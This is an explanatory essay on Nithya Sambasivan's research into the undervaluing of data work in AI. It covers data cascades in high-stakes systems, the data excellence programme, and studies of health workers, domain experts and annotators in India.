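# Nithya Sambasivan on the undervaluing of data work and the call for data excellence

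## Data work and the first call for data excellence, up to 2020

Nithya Sambasivan, a researcher in human-computer interaction, argues that the field of artificial intelligence rewards people who build models and neglects those who produce, document and maintain the data the models learn from. She holds that this neglect leaves data poorly kept and causes systems trained on it to fail in use, sometimes years after the original mistake. She and her colleagues called for "data excellence", which means planning the care of data from the start of a project and supporting it with standards, measurement, infrastructure and rewards.

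Sambasivan's master's and doctoral research dealt with technology for low-income communities in India. She worked with street vendors, sex workers, slum communities and owners of very small businesses, according to *What drives Nithya Sambasivan’s fight for fairness*, a profile by Google, her employer at the time. At Google she led research with underserved communities in emerging markets. Her subjects included gender equity, internet access and grid electrification, according to Reeve's *Working for gender equity online*. She also founded the human-computer interaction group at Google Research India, the company's laboratory in Bangalore. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use technology and how designers can fit it to their lives.

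### One dataset, from the first decision to upkeep

Data work is the human work of defining, collecting, labelling, cleaning, documenting and maintaining the data an AI system uses. For example, labelling eye scans to teach a model to detect disease is data work. Model work is designing, training and tuning the algorithm that learns from the data.

Before anyone photographs an eye, somebody has to decide which disease the model should detect, which patients and clinics to include, which cameras to use and how many grades of severity to distinguish. Making these decisions well requires a domain expert, someone who knows the field where the AI will be used, in this case an ophthalmologist. Nurses and technicians then take the pictures, often on top of their ordinary duties, and record details of the patient and the equipment.

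Next, clinicians look at each image and label it as healthy or diseased. Aroyo, Lease and colleagues (2021), in *Data Excellence for AI*, summarise a talk by Quang Duong on how much medical labelling differs from ordinary online piecework. The tasks are longer and more complex, the graders need medical expertise, and a further layer of managers coordinates them, oversees quality and helps write the grading guidelines. Competent graders can still disagree about a borderline image, so the "right answer" that the model learns depends partly on those guidelines. Engineers then clean the collection by removing duplicates and unreadable images. Conscientious engineers also write dataset documentation, which records how the team made the dataset, what it contains, and what it is and is not fit for.

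Model work begins only at this point. A researcher chooses an algorithm, trains it on most of the scans and tests it on the rest. The usual result is a figure such as accuracy, which measures goodness-of-fit, or how well the model matches the test data. Accuracy does not measure goodness-of-data, which is how faithfully the dataset represents what it is meant to describe. A model that scores very well on sharp photographs from one hospital can be of little use in another.

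Data work resumes once clinics start using the system. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes eye-disease models trained on clean images that failed when small specks of dust appeared on the pictures. One practitioner in India reported errors when nobody properly serviced the cameras every year. So somebody has to maintain the equipment, inspect the incoming scans, and add new ones as the patients or the cameras change.

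Credit for all this is uneven. The researcher who trained the model can publish it, collect citations and compete for better jobs. Senior people at the partner hospital may share in a joint publication or some press attention. The nurse who took the photographs usually gets neither, and often isn't paid adequately for the extra task. This pattern comes from interviews that Sambasivan and colleagues held with 53 AI practitioners in 2020; they did not interview nurses. The term "data worker" covers both the nurse and the paid annotator, since the labour of both produces data for AI.

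### Earlier critics

Parts of this case were already in print. In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers argued that machine-learning systems carry all the usual technical debt of software plus some of their own, much of it from data. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the long-term burden of moving quickly. A team that skips tests and documentation saves time at first, but later changes to the software take extra work, which is the interest on the debt.

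Sculley and colleagues reasoned that compilers and similar tools can trace how one piece of code depends on another, but few such tools exist for tracing which models depend on which stream of data, so long chains of dependence build up unnoticed. For example, a model may take in a miscalibrated signal from another team's system and adjust to the error in training. If the other team then corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model suddenly performs worse, although each change was an improvement on its own. They added that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code and at least 95 per cent "glue code", which gets data into and out of general-purpose packages. They offered that split as an illustration and did not measure it across companies. But they were writing from experience with live systems, and even if the estimate is only roughly right, the algorithm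 is a small part of the job.

Sculley and colleagues wrote little about who does the remaining work or what status those people have. They came closest in suggesting that companies separate "research" and "engineering" roles too sharply, and that this may cause the tangled systems for preparing data.

*The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) is about the standing of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where employers post very small tasks, such as labelling an image, and pay by the piece. Some of the results become training data for AI. An employer can commission thousands of tasks with a few lines of code, and the answers come back in a spreadsheet that identifies each worker only by a string of letters and numbers. The employer may refuse payment without giving a reason. Employers commonly put the same question to several workers and treat the majority answer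 as correct.

Irani argued that this design not only gets tasks done cheaply but also creates a distinction between "innovative" workers and menial ones. Programmers can hand off the tedious part of their work and keep seeing themselves as creators, even though they are also managing a very large workforce. Investors reinforce this habit. At an industry panel Irani describes, a venture capitalist explained that software businesses get higher valuations, and recalled hoping to invest in "a technology company and not a labor company". A firm that depends on human labelling therefore has a financial reason to keep the labellers out of sight.

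The evidence came from four years of involvement in crowdsourcing, including running a website for Mechanical Turk workers, along with several formal interviews and close study of the platform. It is good evidence of how the platform hides its workers, but weaker evidence of what employers in general think of themselves. Other researchers had found similar treatment of workers in settings closer to Sambasivan's own work. Sambasivan and colleagues note that Ismail and Kumar had shown in 2018 that frontline health workers in India were severely under-compensated for the data they recorded.

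*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) addressed a narrower problem, the lack of standard documentation for machine learning datasets, and proposed that each dataset come with a datasheet. In electronics, even the cheapest resistor has one, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended use. Without an equivalent, a machine learning developer could easily train a system on a dataset unsuited to the purpose. Gebru and colleagues feared the consequences would be hard to trace, as when one faulty resistor disturbs a whole circuit.

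They proposed that the creators of every dataset answer a list of questions in seven categories: the motivation for making it, its composition, the collection process, preprocessing, distribution, maintenance, and legal and ethical considerations. Sample questions include who funded the dataset, whether the creators told the people in it what the data was for, whether those people consented and can later withdraw, and who, if anyone, will update the dataset and how often. With such answers for the eye scans, a hospital abroad could judge whether the photographs came from patients and cameras like its own.

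Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that writing a datasheet takes time, and that a detailed one may expose an organisation to legal trouble or reveal proprietary information. Many datasets are also scraped from existing sources, in which case some of the information a datasheet needs no longer exists. They replied that writing a datasheet takes far less effort than preparing the dataset. That is probably true, but it gives no particular person a reason to write one, and they listed incentives among the problems still to solve. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study with practitioners, still uses datasheets as a point of reference, alongside Sambasivan's later findings.

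By 2018, these researchers had described the damaging failures that neglected data causes and the low status of the people who produce data, and had proposed a form of record-keeping. None of them had tried to show that the low status leads to the failures. That link became the centre of Sambasivan's argument.

### The Data Excellence Workshop

The first Data Excellence Workshop took place online in late October 2020. It was part of HCOMP, a conference on human computation, the field that studies how to combine the judgement of many people with computing. The workshop had seven invited talks and three contributed papers, and over 100 people from 60 institutions took part.

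In the call for papers, EasyChair's *DEW2020* (2020), the organisers used the economic idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so they choose by price. Sellers of good products then cannot recover their costs, so they leave, and only the bad products remain. Panos Ipeirotis, a founder of the human computation field, had warned in 2010 that the market for crowdsourced data could become like this. Buyers of labels often have nothing independent to check them against, because the labels themselves will define the right answer, so they choose by cost, speed and volume, which are easy to see.

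This explanation differs from Irani's and implies a different first step. If buyers cannot see quality, more respect for annotators will not help much until somebody works out how to measure the quality of their work.

The organisers looked to software engineering for a remedy. They recalled spacecraft worth billions of dollars that exploded because of a numerical overflow or a missing hyphen in the source code. Engineers studied such disasters and, over decades, developed processes such as code review, standards such as coding conventions, infrastructure for debugging, and incentives to put careful checking before quick release. The organisers argued that data had no comparable framework, and they expected similar disasters.

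The analogy works well for habits but less well for testing. A programmer can often test code against a specification, but a dataset has to match something in the world, and the call for papers acknowledges that "you cannot validate the data by itself". One speaker, Andrea Olgiati, suggested a partial equivalent of software tests, which would check that labels have the right format and the right meaning. A program can check the format unaided, but checking the meaning of a label on an eye scan requires someone who can read eye scans.

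The workshop set out four properties of good data:

- Reliability is the internal consistency of the data and the ability of others to reproduce it. If a second panel of equally qualified clinicians graded the same eye scans and returned very different labels, the dataset would be unreliable.
- Validity is how well the data helps to explain the phenomenon it is about, which researchers test against outside evidence. Education researchers, for example, ask whether school grades correlate with how students fare by other measures. Teachers might grade with perfect consistency and the grades might still predict nothing.
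- Fidelity is how accurately and completely the dataset represents the phenomenon. A collection of Wikipedia sentences, assembled to teach a model to recognise positive and negative sentiment, may serve badly for news articles.
- Maintainability is how well people can keep the data usable over time. A knowledge graph, which is a very large database of linked facts, needs much the same upkeep as a large program, including good documentation, clear owners and a stated reason whenever somebody duplicates existing data.

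In their report on the workshop, Aroyo and colleagues pointed out that accuracy and similar scores reveal little about fidelity or validity, and that no standard metrics for goodness-of-data existed. The workshop had thus identified what the field should measure, but not yet how to measure it. A longer version for the magazine *Interactions*, Lease and Paritosh's *Data Excellence for AI* (2022), adds that research contests still mostly asked entrants to improve models rather than data.

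Workshop participants also meant different things by excellence. The organisers proposed that excellent data accurately represents a phenomenon, is collected and used responsibly, and is maintainable, reusable and able to explain something. Peter Hallinan, an invited speaker, defined excellence as the best trade-off between quality, cost and speed within fixed constraints. By this definition, a cheap and rough dataset could count as excellent for an undemanding product. That matters more for high-stakes AI, the area Sambasivan had chosen to study, than for film recommendations. High-stakes AI is AI used where errors affect safety or well-being, such as in health care, credit or conservation.

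Her part in the workshop was small. The organisers were Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo of Google, Matthew Lease of Amazon and the University of Texas at Austin, and Mike Schaekermann of Amazon and the University of Waterloo. The same four wrote the report. Sambasivan, Aroyo and Paritosh co-wrote one of the three contributed papers, on reliability and fidelity in high-stakes AI, which Sambasivan's colleague Shivani Kapania presented.

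Paritosh and Aroyo were central to the wider programme. Paritosh had designed the systems people used to curate Freebase and the Google Knowledge Graph, two very large databases of facts, and had helped to organise a series of earlier workshops on crowdsourced data. Both gave invited talks at a December 2020 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Paritosh's was *Achieving Data Excellence* (2020) and Aroyo's was *Data Excellence*.

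It is hard to divide the ideas more finely than that, because the two texts overlap. Sambasivan and colleagues call data "the most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI", and the workshop report has almost the same words and much of the same passage on goodness-of-fit. Aroyo and Paritosh co-wrote both texts. When Sambasivan and colleagues list what data excellence requires, they give processes, standards, infrastructure and incentives, which are the headings of the workshop's software analogy, and they cite the workshop for further measures. Data excellence was a shared programme, and Sambasivan's distinct contribution was to lead the fieldwork. Between May and July 2020, before the workshop met, she and her colleagues asked people who build high-stakes systems what happens when the data is poor.

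## The 2021 interview study and the argument about rewards

Sambasivan and colleagues published the results at CHI 2021, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The paper's title, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, quotes an interviewee who was building health-care AI in India. The researchers call a chain of compounding harmful effects that begins with a data problem, and usually surfaces much later, a "data cascade". They argued that cascades are common in high-stakes AI, that the field sets them off by undervaluing data work, and that they are often avoidable. The interviews are good evidence that cascades were common among these practitioners, but weaker evidence that undervaluing data work caused them.

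### How the researchers gathered and counted the accounts

Of the 53 practitioners, 23 lived or worked mainly on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa, including ten in Nigeria. Startups employed 28, large companies 16 and universities nine. Health was the largest field, with 19 people, followed by food and farming with ten. Others worked on credit, climate, public safety or wildlife. They were technical leads, founders and developers, so they could describe a project from the collection of its data to its use, but they observed the work of nurses, patrollers and annotators rather than doing it themselves.

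The interviews took place by video call and lasted about 75 minutes each. The researchers asked practitioners where the data came from, how they judged its quality, what happened later when it was poor, who was accountable, what the incentives were and what might help.

The researchers found participants through developer communities, mailing lists and personal contacts. They combined purposive sampling, which selects people for their relevant experience, with snowball sampling, in which participants help recruit people they know. These methods are reasonable for finding a few dozen people in a scattered line of work, and much interview research doesn't need a representative sample. But acquaintances tend to resemble one another. According to *Sampling in epidemiological research*, a guide to choosing participants for health studies, snowball sampling can produce major bias because it does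 not identify a balanced cross-section of the population. The percentages therefore describe these 53 people and are not estimates for AI projects in general.

To produce the percentages, two of the researchers read the transcripts several times and sorted what they found into categories, which the team refined to 18. They then coded each transcript for the problems that the participant reported. They did not measure how often two coders would classify the same account in the same way, because they considered the codes part of their process and not its product. That is an accepted position in interview research, but it is harder to defend when a paper reports figures to a tenth of a per cent, since one coder might classify an account as a cascade and another as an ordinary equipment fault.

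### From rewards to late failures

The argument begins with careers, since work on models brings the citations that help people get jobs. Papers about datasets mostly went to less prestigious conference tracks. Startups had the same incentive because they were under pressure to also serve as research divisions.

An engineer who spends a month raising a model's accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent can put the figure in a paper or a case for promotion. One who spends that month getting clinics to record which camera took each scan may prevent a failure, but will have no similar figure to report because the failure never happened. Sambasivan and colleagues reported that improvements to data are hard to track, and that employers and the field at large rarely reward them.

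Financial incentives also discouraged data work. Participants found it hard to persuade clients and funders to pay for good collection and labelling, especially in India and in East and West Africa, where markets were young and sensitive to price. Clients expected "magic" from AI, meaning high performance without much thought for the data. Some practitioners responded by "hacking" a model's performance for a client demonstration, adjusting the training settings until the score rose without changing the data.

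Under these pressures, teams hurried to build a working prototype. Mistakes in collecting or labelling the data stayed hidden, because a model can score well if its test data has the same gaps as its training data. The problems appeared later, often once people were using the system, and in some cases after two to three years. By then the team might have to collect the data again or abandon the project.

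This delay also helps keep rewards as they are. If nobody can measure the quality of data at the start, a manager has little basis for rewarding it, and a team has no early warning that would justify spending more. Sambasivan and colleagues argued that better incentives depend on better measures, since "it is hard to improve something we can not measure". Their account thus combines Irani's point about status with the workshop's point about buyers who cannot see quality.

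The claim about publishing has support from outside the interviews. Sambasivan and colleagues cited Wagstaff's essay *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) when they stated that all of AI development undervalues data work. Wagstaff argued that reviewers accepted a new algorithm or theoretical analysis as a contribution, but not the work of deciding what data to collect or of putting a result to use. Wagstaff also surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 148 with experiments, one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. That count shows how little attention researchers paid to those fields, though it doesn't measure the quality of their data.

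Vanschoren and Yeung, who organised a new track for dataset papers at the NeurIPS conference, provide better evidence. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, they wrote that fewer than five accepted papers a year focused on proposing new datasets, and they blamed a lack of incentives. They cited Sambasivan's paper, so their diagnosis is not wholly independent, but the figure describes their own conference. They also blamed reviewing rules that suited algorithm papers. For example, reviewers were not supposed to know who had written a paper, but it is often impossible to hide who made a dataset. Such a rule can hold back a researcher's career even if everyone on the committee admires data work.

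All this supports the first steps of the argument, that the field rewards models more than data. The evidence for the later steps, that low rewards lead to careless work and that careless work leads to failure, is mainly the practitioners' own accounts.

### Four types of cascade

Of the 53 practitioners, 49 (92 per cent) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3 per cent) reported two or more in a given project. The definition of a cascade includes wasted time and effort as well as harm to patients, so the 92 per cent is not a rate of serious accidents. Thirty-nine people (74 per cent) had collected data from scratch with field partners such as clinics and farmers. Many of them admitted they had been unprepared for this, and some had given up on projects as a result.

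Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades into four types. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people, some of whom reported more than one type:

| Type of cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical-world brittleness | 29 (54.7%) | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Inadequate domain expertise | 23 (43.4%) | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Conflicting rewards | 17 (32.1%) | 7 | 8 | 2 |
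| Poor documentation | 11 (20.8%) | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Physical-world brittleness means that a model trained on tidy data breaks in a messy, changing world. Two practitioners in India worked on a system that detected traffic violations from camera images, and it could miss violations if the weather moved a camera even slightly. A practitioner in the US was mapping landslides by comparing pictures from before and after, and the model mistook clouds, new houses and fresh vegetation for landslides. Human behaviour also changes, and another US participant explained that a model of the COVID-19 pandemic needed entirely different assumptions on day 100 than on day 1. Brittleness took the longest of all the types to appear, almost always after the system was in use.

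Cascades result when engineers have to make decisions about data without enough expertise in the field. One practitioner in India, who was working with insurance companies' past decisions to accept or deny claims, estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of them were wrong. The model learned from the wrong decisions as if they were correct, and nobody could go back and fix the records. Two assessors might also disagree about the same claim, so it is hard to tell which records are wrong. Several teams did work with domain experts, but mostly to collect data or to find out what had gone wrong with an existing model.

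Conflicting rewards arise when a project depends on people who record data on top of another job. The founder of a health startup in India recalled talking to a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month. The worker had collected good data at first, but the salary did not increase and would stay the same whatever the worker did. The worker eventually lost the motivation to do the data work.

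Some problems had causes other than pay. In another Indian health project, 25 to 30 per cent of doctors' recordings ran for less than ten minutes, too short to be useful, and the team had to explain to the doctors why the length mattered. Paying people also did not guarantee good data. Some field workers reportedly invented data when they were unpaid or paid by the task, and high payments sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data, which skewed the dataset.

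Conflicting rewards affected 8 of the 14 people in the African group (57.1 per cent) and 2 of the 16 in the American group (12.5 per cent). The difference is striking, but the groups are so small that one person more or less would move the African figure by seven percentage points. If the two regions did not really differ, random samples of this size would produce a gap at least this wide about 2 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the researchers did not draw random samples, and the projects differed in other ways.

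The American practitioners could largely start from existing material such as satellite images and public datasets, while most of those in Africa and India had to collect data with field partners. A team without field partners can't come into conflict with them over rewards. The gap may therefore reflect who had to gather new data at least as much as how fairly anyone paid for it.

Poor documentation caused trouble when data passed between organisations without its metadata, such as details of when, where and with what equipment it was recorded. A practitioner in the US lost four months of medical robotics data because metadata was missing and collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. Two other practitioners, who studied marine life in a Nordic ocean, planned their data collection and took ample notes. When they later had to diagnose a problem with the data,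 a note of the time of a lunch break helped them save a large part of the dataset.

### Do rewards explain the failures?

Sambasivan and colleagues found that the participants knew data quality mattered and were deeply committed to the vulnerable people their systems were meant to serve, yet nearly all of them had experienced a data cascade. When people want good data and still don't get it, the reason probably lies in their circumstances, so this finding favours incentives over indifference as an explanation. The evidence is modest, because few people would tell an interviewer that they don't care about patients. It also supports other explanations based on circumstances, such as poor training or a shortage of money, equally well.

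Brittleness, the most common type, is also the hardest to blame on rewards. Rain will move a roadside camera however well a company treats its data staff. Sambasivan and colleagues in effect attributed part of the problem to teams training their models on pristine data. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a summary for Google's research blog, likewise lists noise-free training data among the most common causes of cascades. A team that wants a high score has a reason to prefer clean images. But a team with excellent incentives could still fail to foresee a drop of oil on a lens, and the interviews don't show how many of the 29 cases would have turned out differently with better incentives.

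The 32.1 per cent figure for conflicting rewards concerns nurses, doctors and patrollers whose interests differ from those of the AI team, so it does not measure the share of failures caused by the prestige of model work. The argument starts from the career rewards of the people who build models. The paper gives no percentage for these rewards, only statements about what "many" practitioners described.

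Lack of training is a rival explanation to poor rewards. An American academic told the researchers that computer scientists never learn to think actively about data collection. A practitioner in West Africa said that courses concentrate on models and tools and rarely cover data cleaning. Somebody who has never learned to design a labelling task will probably do it badly at first, whatever the reward. Sambasivan and colleagues would answer that courses neglect data because the field undervalues it. That may be right, but the interviews cannot establish it. Poor training and poor rewards can also occur together. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) reports both among the partners of a single project.

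Scarce resources could also produce many of the same failures. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups and smaller companies. One startup, whose data consisted mostly of videos of dogs, found that its model sometimes got unpredictably worse when retrained on a larger collection. A big technology company can train several models on the same data and keep the best one, but this startup couldn't afford to. It therefore put off adding new and more varied data until its users' needs strictly required it. A lack of money explains this decision, whatever the prestige of data work.

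Hopkins and Booth also found evidence that incentives matter. Their participants reported that teams frequently used a model's accuracy to appease investors, which may lead them to prioritize varied data less. Scarcity and incentives are hard to separate in a small company, because the investors who reward high scores also decide what the company can afford.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar teams that rewarded data work differently. Sambasivan and colleagues had no such comparison group, nor one from lower-stakes AI. They believed that the same difficulties exist throughout AI development, but acknowledged that they had analyzed only high-stakes projects. In the abstract they write that conventional practices "triggered" the cascades, but when discussing individual types they usually write that those practices "appeared to" set them off, a wording that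 fits the evidence better.

The study's closest thing to a comparison is between its own participants. The teams with the fewest cascades checked their work step by step, ran their models frequently, worked closely with domain experts and field partners, kept clear documentation and monitored incoming data. Sambasivan and colleagues concluded that cascades are largely avoidable. This is plausible, and much of the list is ordinary good practice in software engineering. But they did not report how many teams worked this way, and they added that success also depended on money, available experts, relaxed deadlines and stable regulation, so the careful teams may have had fewer cascades because their circumstances were better.

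Evidence that the checks work wouldn't show whether better rewards would lead more teams to adopt them. Practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* described a different obstacle. They said no role is responsible for the whole chain, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct.

Sambasivan and colleagues acknowledged some limits of their study. The pandemic kept them from watching people at work, and 45 of the 53 participants were men, which they attributed to the AI industry's gender imbalance and to limitations in their sampling. They considered the self-reports valid because they had approached each theme through several questions and asked for examples. This helps guard against vague answers, but it can't reveal problems that the participants had not yet discovered. Practitioners had been unaware of the most severe cascades for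 a long time, so the interviews may have missed others.

The study also did not interview the people on the other side of the reward conflicts. The health worker's complaint reached the researchers through the founder of a startup. An American wildlife researcher complained that people in the field forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded data every hour instead of every five minutes, as the model required. Those people might have described a badly designed app, or an instruction that nobody had explained to them. The study did not interview paid annotators either, but Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 of them in India for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022).

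## Her proposals and her turn to the people who produce data, 2021–2022

Sambasivan and colleagues ended their paper on data cascades with a list of reforms. They addressed most of these to institutions, because a careful team can avoid some cascades alone but can't change what conferences publish or what employers reward. In 2022 Sambasivan co-wrote three more papers on the people who supply and label data, two of which included interviews with those people.

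### Who would have to act

Under the proposals, conference organisers and reviewers would treat research on data as mainstream and expect the same hypotheses, experiments and tests from it as from other research. Anyone presenting a new technique would have to disclose the dataset's documentation, provenance (where the data came from) and ethical issues. Datasheets had been voluntary, but this rule would give the person presenting the technique a reason to write one, since the paper could not be published without it. However, reviewers can check much more easily whether a datasheet is complete than whether it is accurate.

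Under Sambasivan's proposals, employers would count data collection, pipeline maintenance, documentation and dataset repair in promotions and peer reviews, much as they already reward good software engineering. An engineer who spent a month getting clinics to record which camera took each scan could then cite that work when seeking promotion. Managers would still need a way to judge its quality.

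Under the proposals, AI teams would work with domain experts and field partners throughout a project. Many teams had consulted them only once, or only after something broke. Experts would help define the problem, decide how often to collect data, spot anomalies and check the model's output. For example, a patroller consulted early could have told the American wildlife team whether it was practical to record a position every five minutes.

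Partners would also share the rewards, for example through joint publications. This is the weakest of the proposals, because the interviews had already shown that such arrangements mostly benefit senior people at partner organisations. A health worker earning 3,000 rupees a month probably needs higher pay more than co-authorship. Sambasivan and colleagues criticised the inadequate pay, but did not include raising it among their examples of shared rewards.

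Universities would teach students to collect, curate and document data, and to work with people from other fields, whereas most courses now supply clean, ready-made datasets. Much of the teaching material already exists in human-computer interaction. Changing attitudes may be harder. Sambasivan and colleagues quote a joke attributed to Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. They replied that the quantity of data had brought the easy gains but would not solve harder, more subjective problems. That judgement looks weaker now for general language tasks, because developers have since made large gains with bigger models and far more text. It is more convincing for a rare disease in a rural district, where nobody has a large stock of data.

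The last group of reforms concerned the Global South. Free code and online courses gave practitioners in every region access to similar models, but those in India and in East and West Africa had far less data and computing power than those in the US. Sambasivan and colleagues proposed open datasets with personal details removed, and free tools and training for collecting data. They also wanted clients and civil society groups to learn enough about machine learning to ask about more than a model's accuracy.

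Their larger aim was to shift power over data from the Global North to the South. In their view, the AI industry treats the South as a source of cheap annotation, a market from which to extract data, or a recipient of charity. Open datasets would make it cheaper for a startup in Lagos to begin work. But a large foreign company could use the same free data with more computing power, so openness alone may not shift much power. People in the South would also need a say in what data is collected and who may use it, and the paper does not explain how they would get one.

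### The poaching model

Sambasivan and colleagues called for ways to measure goodness-of-data while a team is still collecting data, because better rewards depend on better measures. They illustrated the need with models that predict where poachers will strike.

One of their interviewees had worked on such a model in India. When the team put it into use, patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong. The team then learned that its data was missing most of the poaching attacks. Resources for patrols were already short, so bad predictions could concentrate patrols in some areas and leave others open to poachers.

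Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose that poaching occurs in 100 areas of a reserve, but patrols have recorded it in only 40. A model identifies 38 of those 40 areas and none of the other 60. Recall is the share of real cases that a model finds:

- Measured recall, against the patrol records, is 38 ÷ 40, or 95 per cent.
- True recall, against all the poaching, is 38 ÷ 100, or 38 per cent.

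The 95 per cent describes goodness-of-fit, and more careful testing on the same records would not reveal the gap.

The example also shows why rewards go to the wrong work. An engineer who perfects the model, so that it finds all 40 recorded areas, raises measured recall to 100 per cent but true recall to only 40 per cent. If patrollers instead document 30 more areas, and the retrained model finds 95 per cent of the 70 now on record, true recall rises to about 67 per cent. The patrollers have improved the system far more than the engineer would have, but measured recall, the team's usual score, is still 95 per cent.

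A measure that would give the patrollers credit is hard to build. To calculate true recall, the team would have to know about the 60 unrecorded areas, but if it did, they would already be in the dataset. The team could send patrols to randomly chosen areas and see how much poaching they find. But that takes people away from places where they expect poachers, and a patrol can walk past a hidden snare.

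Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and one of their methods is to survey twice and compare the results. Suppose a second patrol finds poaching in 30 areas, of which 12 are among the 40 that the first patrol found. The second patrol has found 30 per cent of the first patrol's areas. If it also found 30 per cent of all the areas with poaching, the total is 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100. This works only if the two patrols search independently. If both keep to the same roads, they might both find the same 24 areas, and the estimate would fall to 50. The team would then believe that the 46 areas it had recorded were most of the total, when they were less than half.

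Even a correct count would not show what else is missing. Wildlife practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that they later needed details they had not recorded: whether a person in the data was a villager, a wildlife worker or a poacher, whether the land was farm or forest, and where the water was. Someone who knows the reserve could have told them at the start what to record, so better measurement depends partly on how AI teams treat domain experts.

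### Domain experts as data collectors

For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources. The developers treated domain experts, such as farmers and radiologists, as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts' work habits. They saw the experts as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, or as the dataset itself, and tried to improve the data by disciplining them.

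Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling. In labour studies, the term means breaking skilled work into simple steps, so the worker uses less judgement and the manager gains control. Suppose a farmer can tell a diseased crop from a thirsty one by the leaves, the soil, the recent weather and the state of the next field. An app asks the farmer to photograph one leaf from a fixed distance and choose a label from a list. The model learns from the photograph and the label, and most of what the farmer knows never reaches the developers.

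Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan propose co-creation, in which developers would bring in domain experts as full technical experts who help design both the dataset and the model. The farmer might point out that a single leaf is not enough, or that the list leaves out the most common local disease. They also want developers to account for the surplus labour in AI models, meaning the unpaid work that experts put into them.

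This study also relies on developers' accounts. That strengthens its claim about attitudes, because developers are the best source on how developers see experts, and few people would call their partners lazy to an interviewer unless they thought it a normal thing to say. The interviews are also good evidence that projects used only a small part of what the experts knew. They are much weaker evidence that anyone lost skills or standing, since a radiologist who labels scans for an hour a week is still a radiologist. Researchers would have to follow the experts themselves over time to show deskilling in this stronger sense. Developers' accounts also cannot establish whether the accusations of laziness were fair.

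### What health workers and annotators reported

*When is Machine Learning Data Good?* (2022) tested those accusations more directly. Divy Thakkar and Azra Ismail led the study, and Sambasivan was the fifth of six authors. The team followed public health data in India from collection to model building, interviewing 23 frontline health workers who collect the data, 13 data stewards who enter and combine the records, and ten machine learning developers. The interviews took place between May and August 2020, almost the same months as those for the 2021 paper, so Sambasivan's interest in data workers began before that paper came out.

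Developers and stewards often blamed bad data on lazy or unmotivated collectors. The health workers described other reasons for the gaps. Some houses were unsafe to visit at certain hours, and participants said some colleagues from oppressed castes struggled to enter upper-caste homes. Health workers also deliberately kept some information off the forms, memorising what women confided in them about missed periods or domestic abuse. A developer sees only an empty field, and if they clean the data by deleting incomplete rows, as is common, the households that were hardest to reach may disappear from the dataset.

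The three groups also had different ideas of good data. Developers wanted many well-labelled variables, while stewards wanted complete entries for government reports. Health workers were paid for each completed task and used the register mainly to prove they had done the work, so it had to look complete and tidy. They therefore recorded more about the activities that paid well. They received 14 US dollars a month for COVID-19 surveys of a hundred houses a day. Few of them knew what happened to the data afterwards, and the stewards did not know either.

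This evidence undermines laziness as a general explanation, but it does not show that every worker recorded data honestly. Stewards reported invented entries, and health workers had reasons not to admit inventing any. Charities had helped recruit them, and a charity representative sat in on ten of the interviews, though without interrupting. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that repeated surveys of the same families may have encouraged false reporting. If so, officials could reduce it by ordering fewer surveys.

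For *Whose AI Dream?*, Ding Wang and two co-authors, the last of them Sambasivan, studied people whose main job is data work. Between December 2020 and July 2021 they interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 industry experts (most of whom ran annotation operations) and 12 practitioners who used annotated data. Nearly all the annotators had worked as employees of annotation firms, with a salary and benefits that workers on Mechanical Turk lack. Most labelled images for self-driving cars.

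All 25 annotators had a degree in engineering or technology. Firms had tested their programming in job interviews, but the job never required it. More than half had seen annotation as a first step towards a career in AI engineering. Only one had moved into data science, and he owed that to online courses. Annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months, and salaries rose only with promotion.

Firms raised the daily target as soon as most annotators could meet it. One annotator's target went from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Rejected images from the day before did not count towards the total. Annotators often worked ten hours or more, and all of them said they received nothing for the extra time.

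Three layers of checks brought accuracy to around 98 per cent before delivery. Accuracy here meant agreement with the client's instructions, which could be wrong. One annotator's team had labelled grass beside a road, and the client rejected the work because the labels did not separate dry grass from gravel, although the guidelines had never asked for this. The annotator pointed out that where a fence stood in front of the grass, the car would never get near enough for the difference to matter. His superiors dismissed this as laziness. He may have been wrong about what the model needed, but he was raising a question about goodness-of-data, which the firm did not want from its annotators.

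Wang and colleagues recruited through agencies and reached few people outside the car industry, so other annotators, such as those who label medical images, may have different experiences. Many annotators in the study were proud of their work and knew that AI depended on it. LIRNEasia's *The shift in AI data work from gig platforms to professional expertise* (2025) describes AI data workers as now often being full-time specialists on competitive salaries in high-wage countries. If so, the status of data work has risen partly because different people are doing it, which does little to help the engineers in India.

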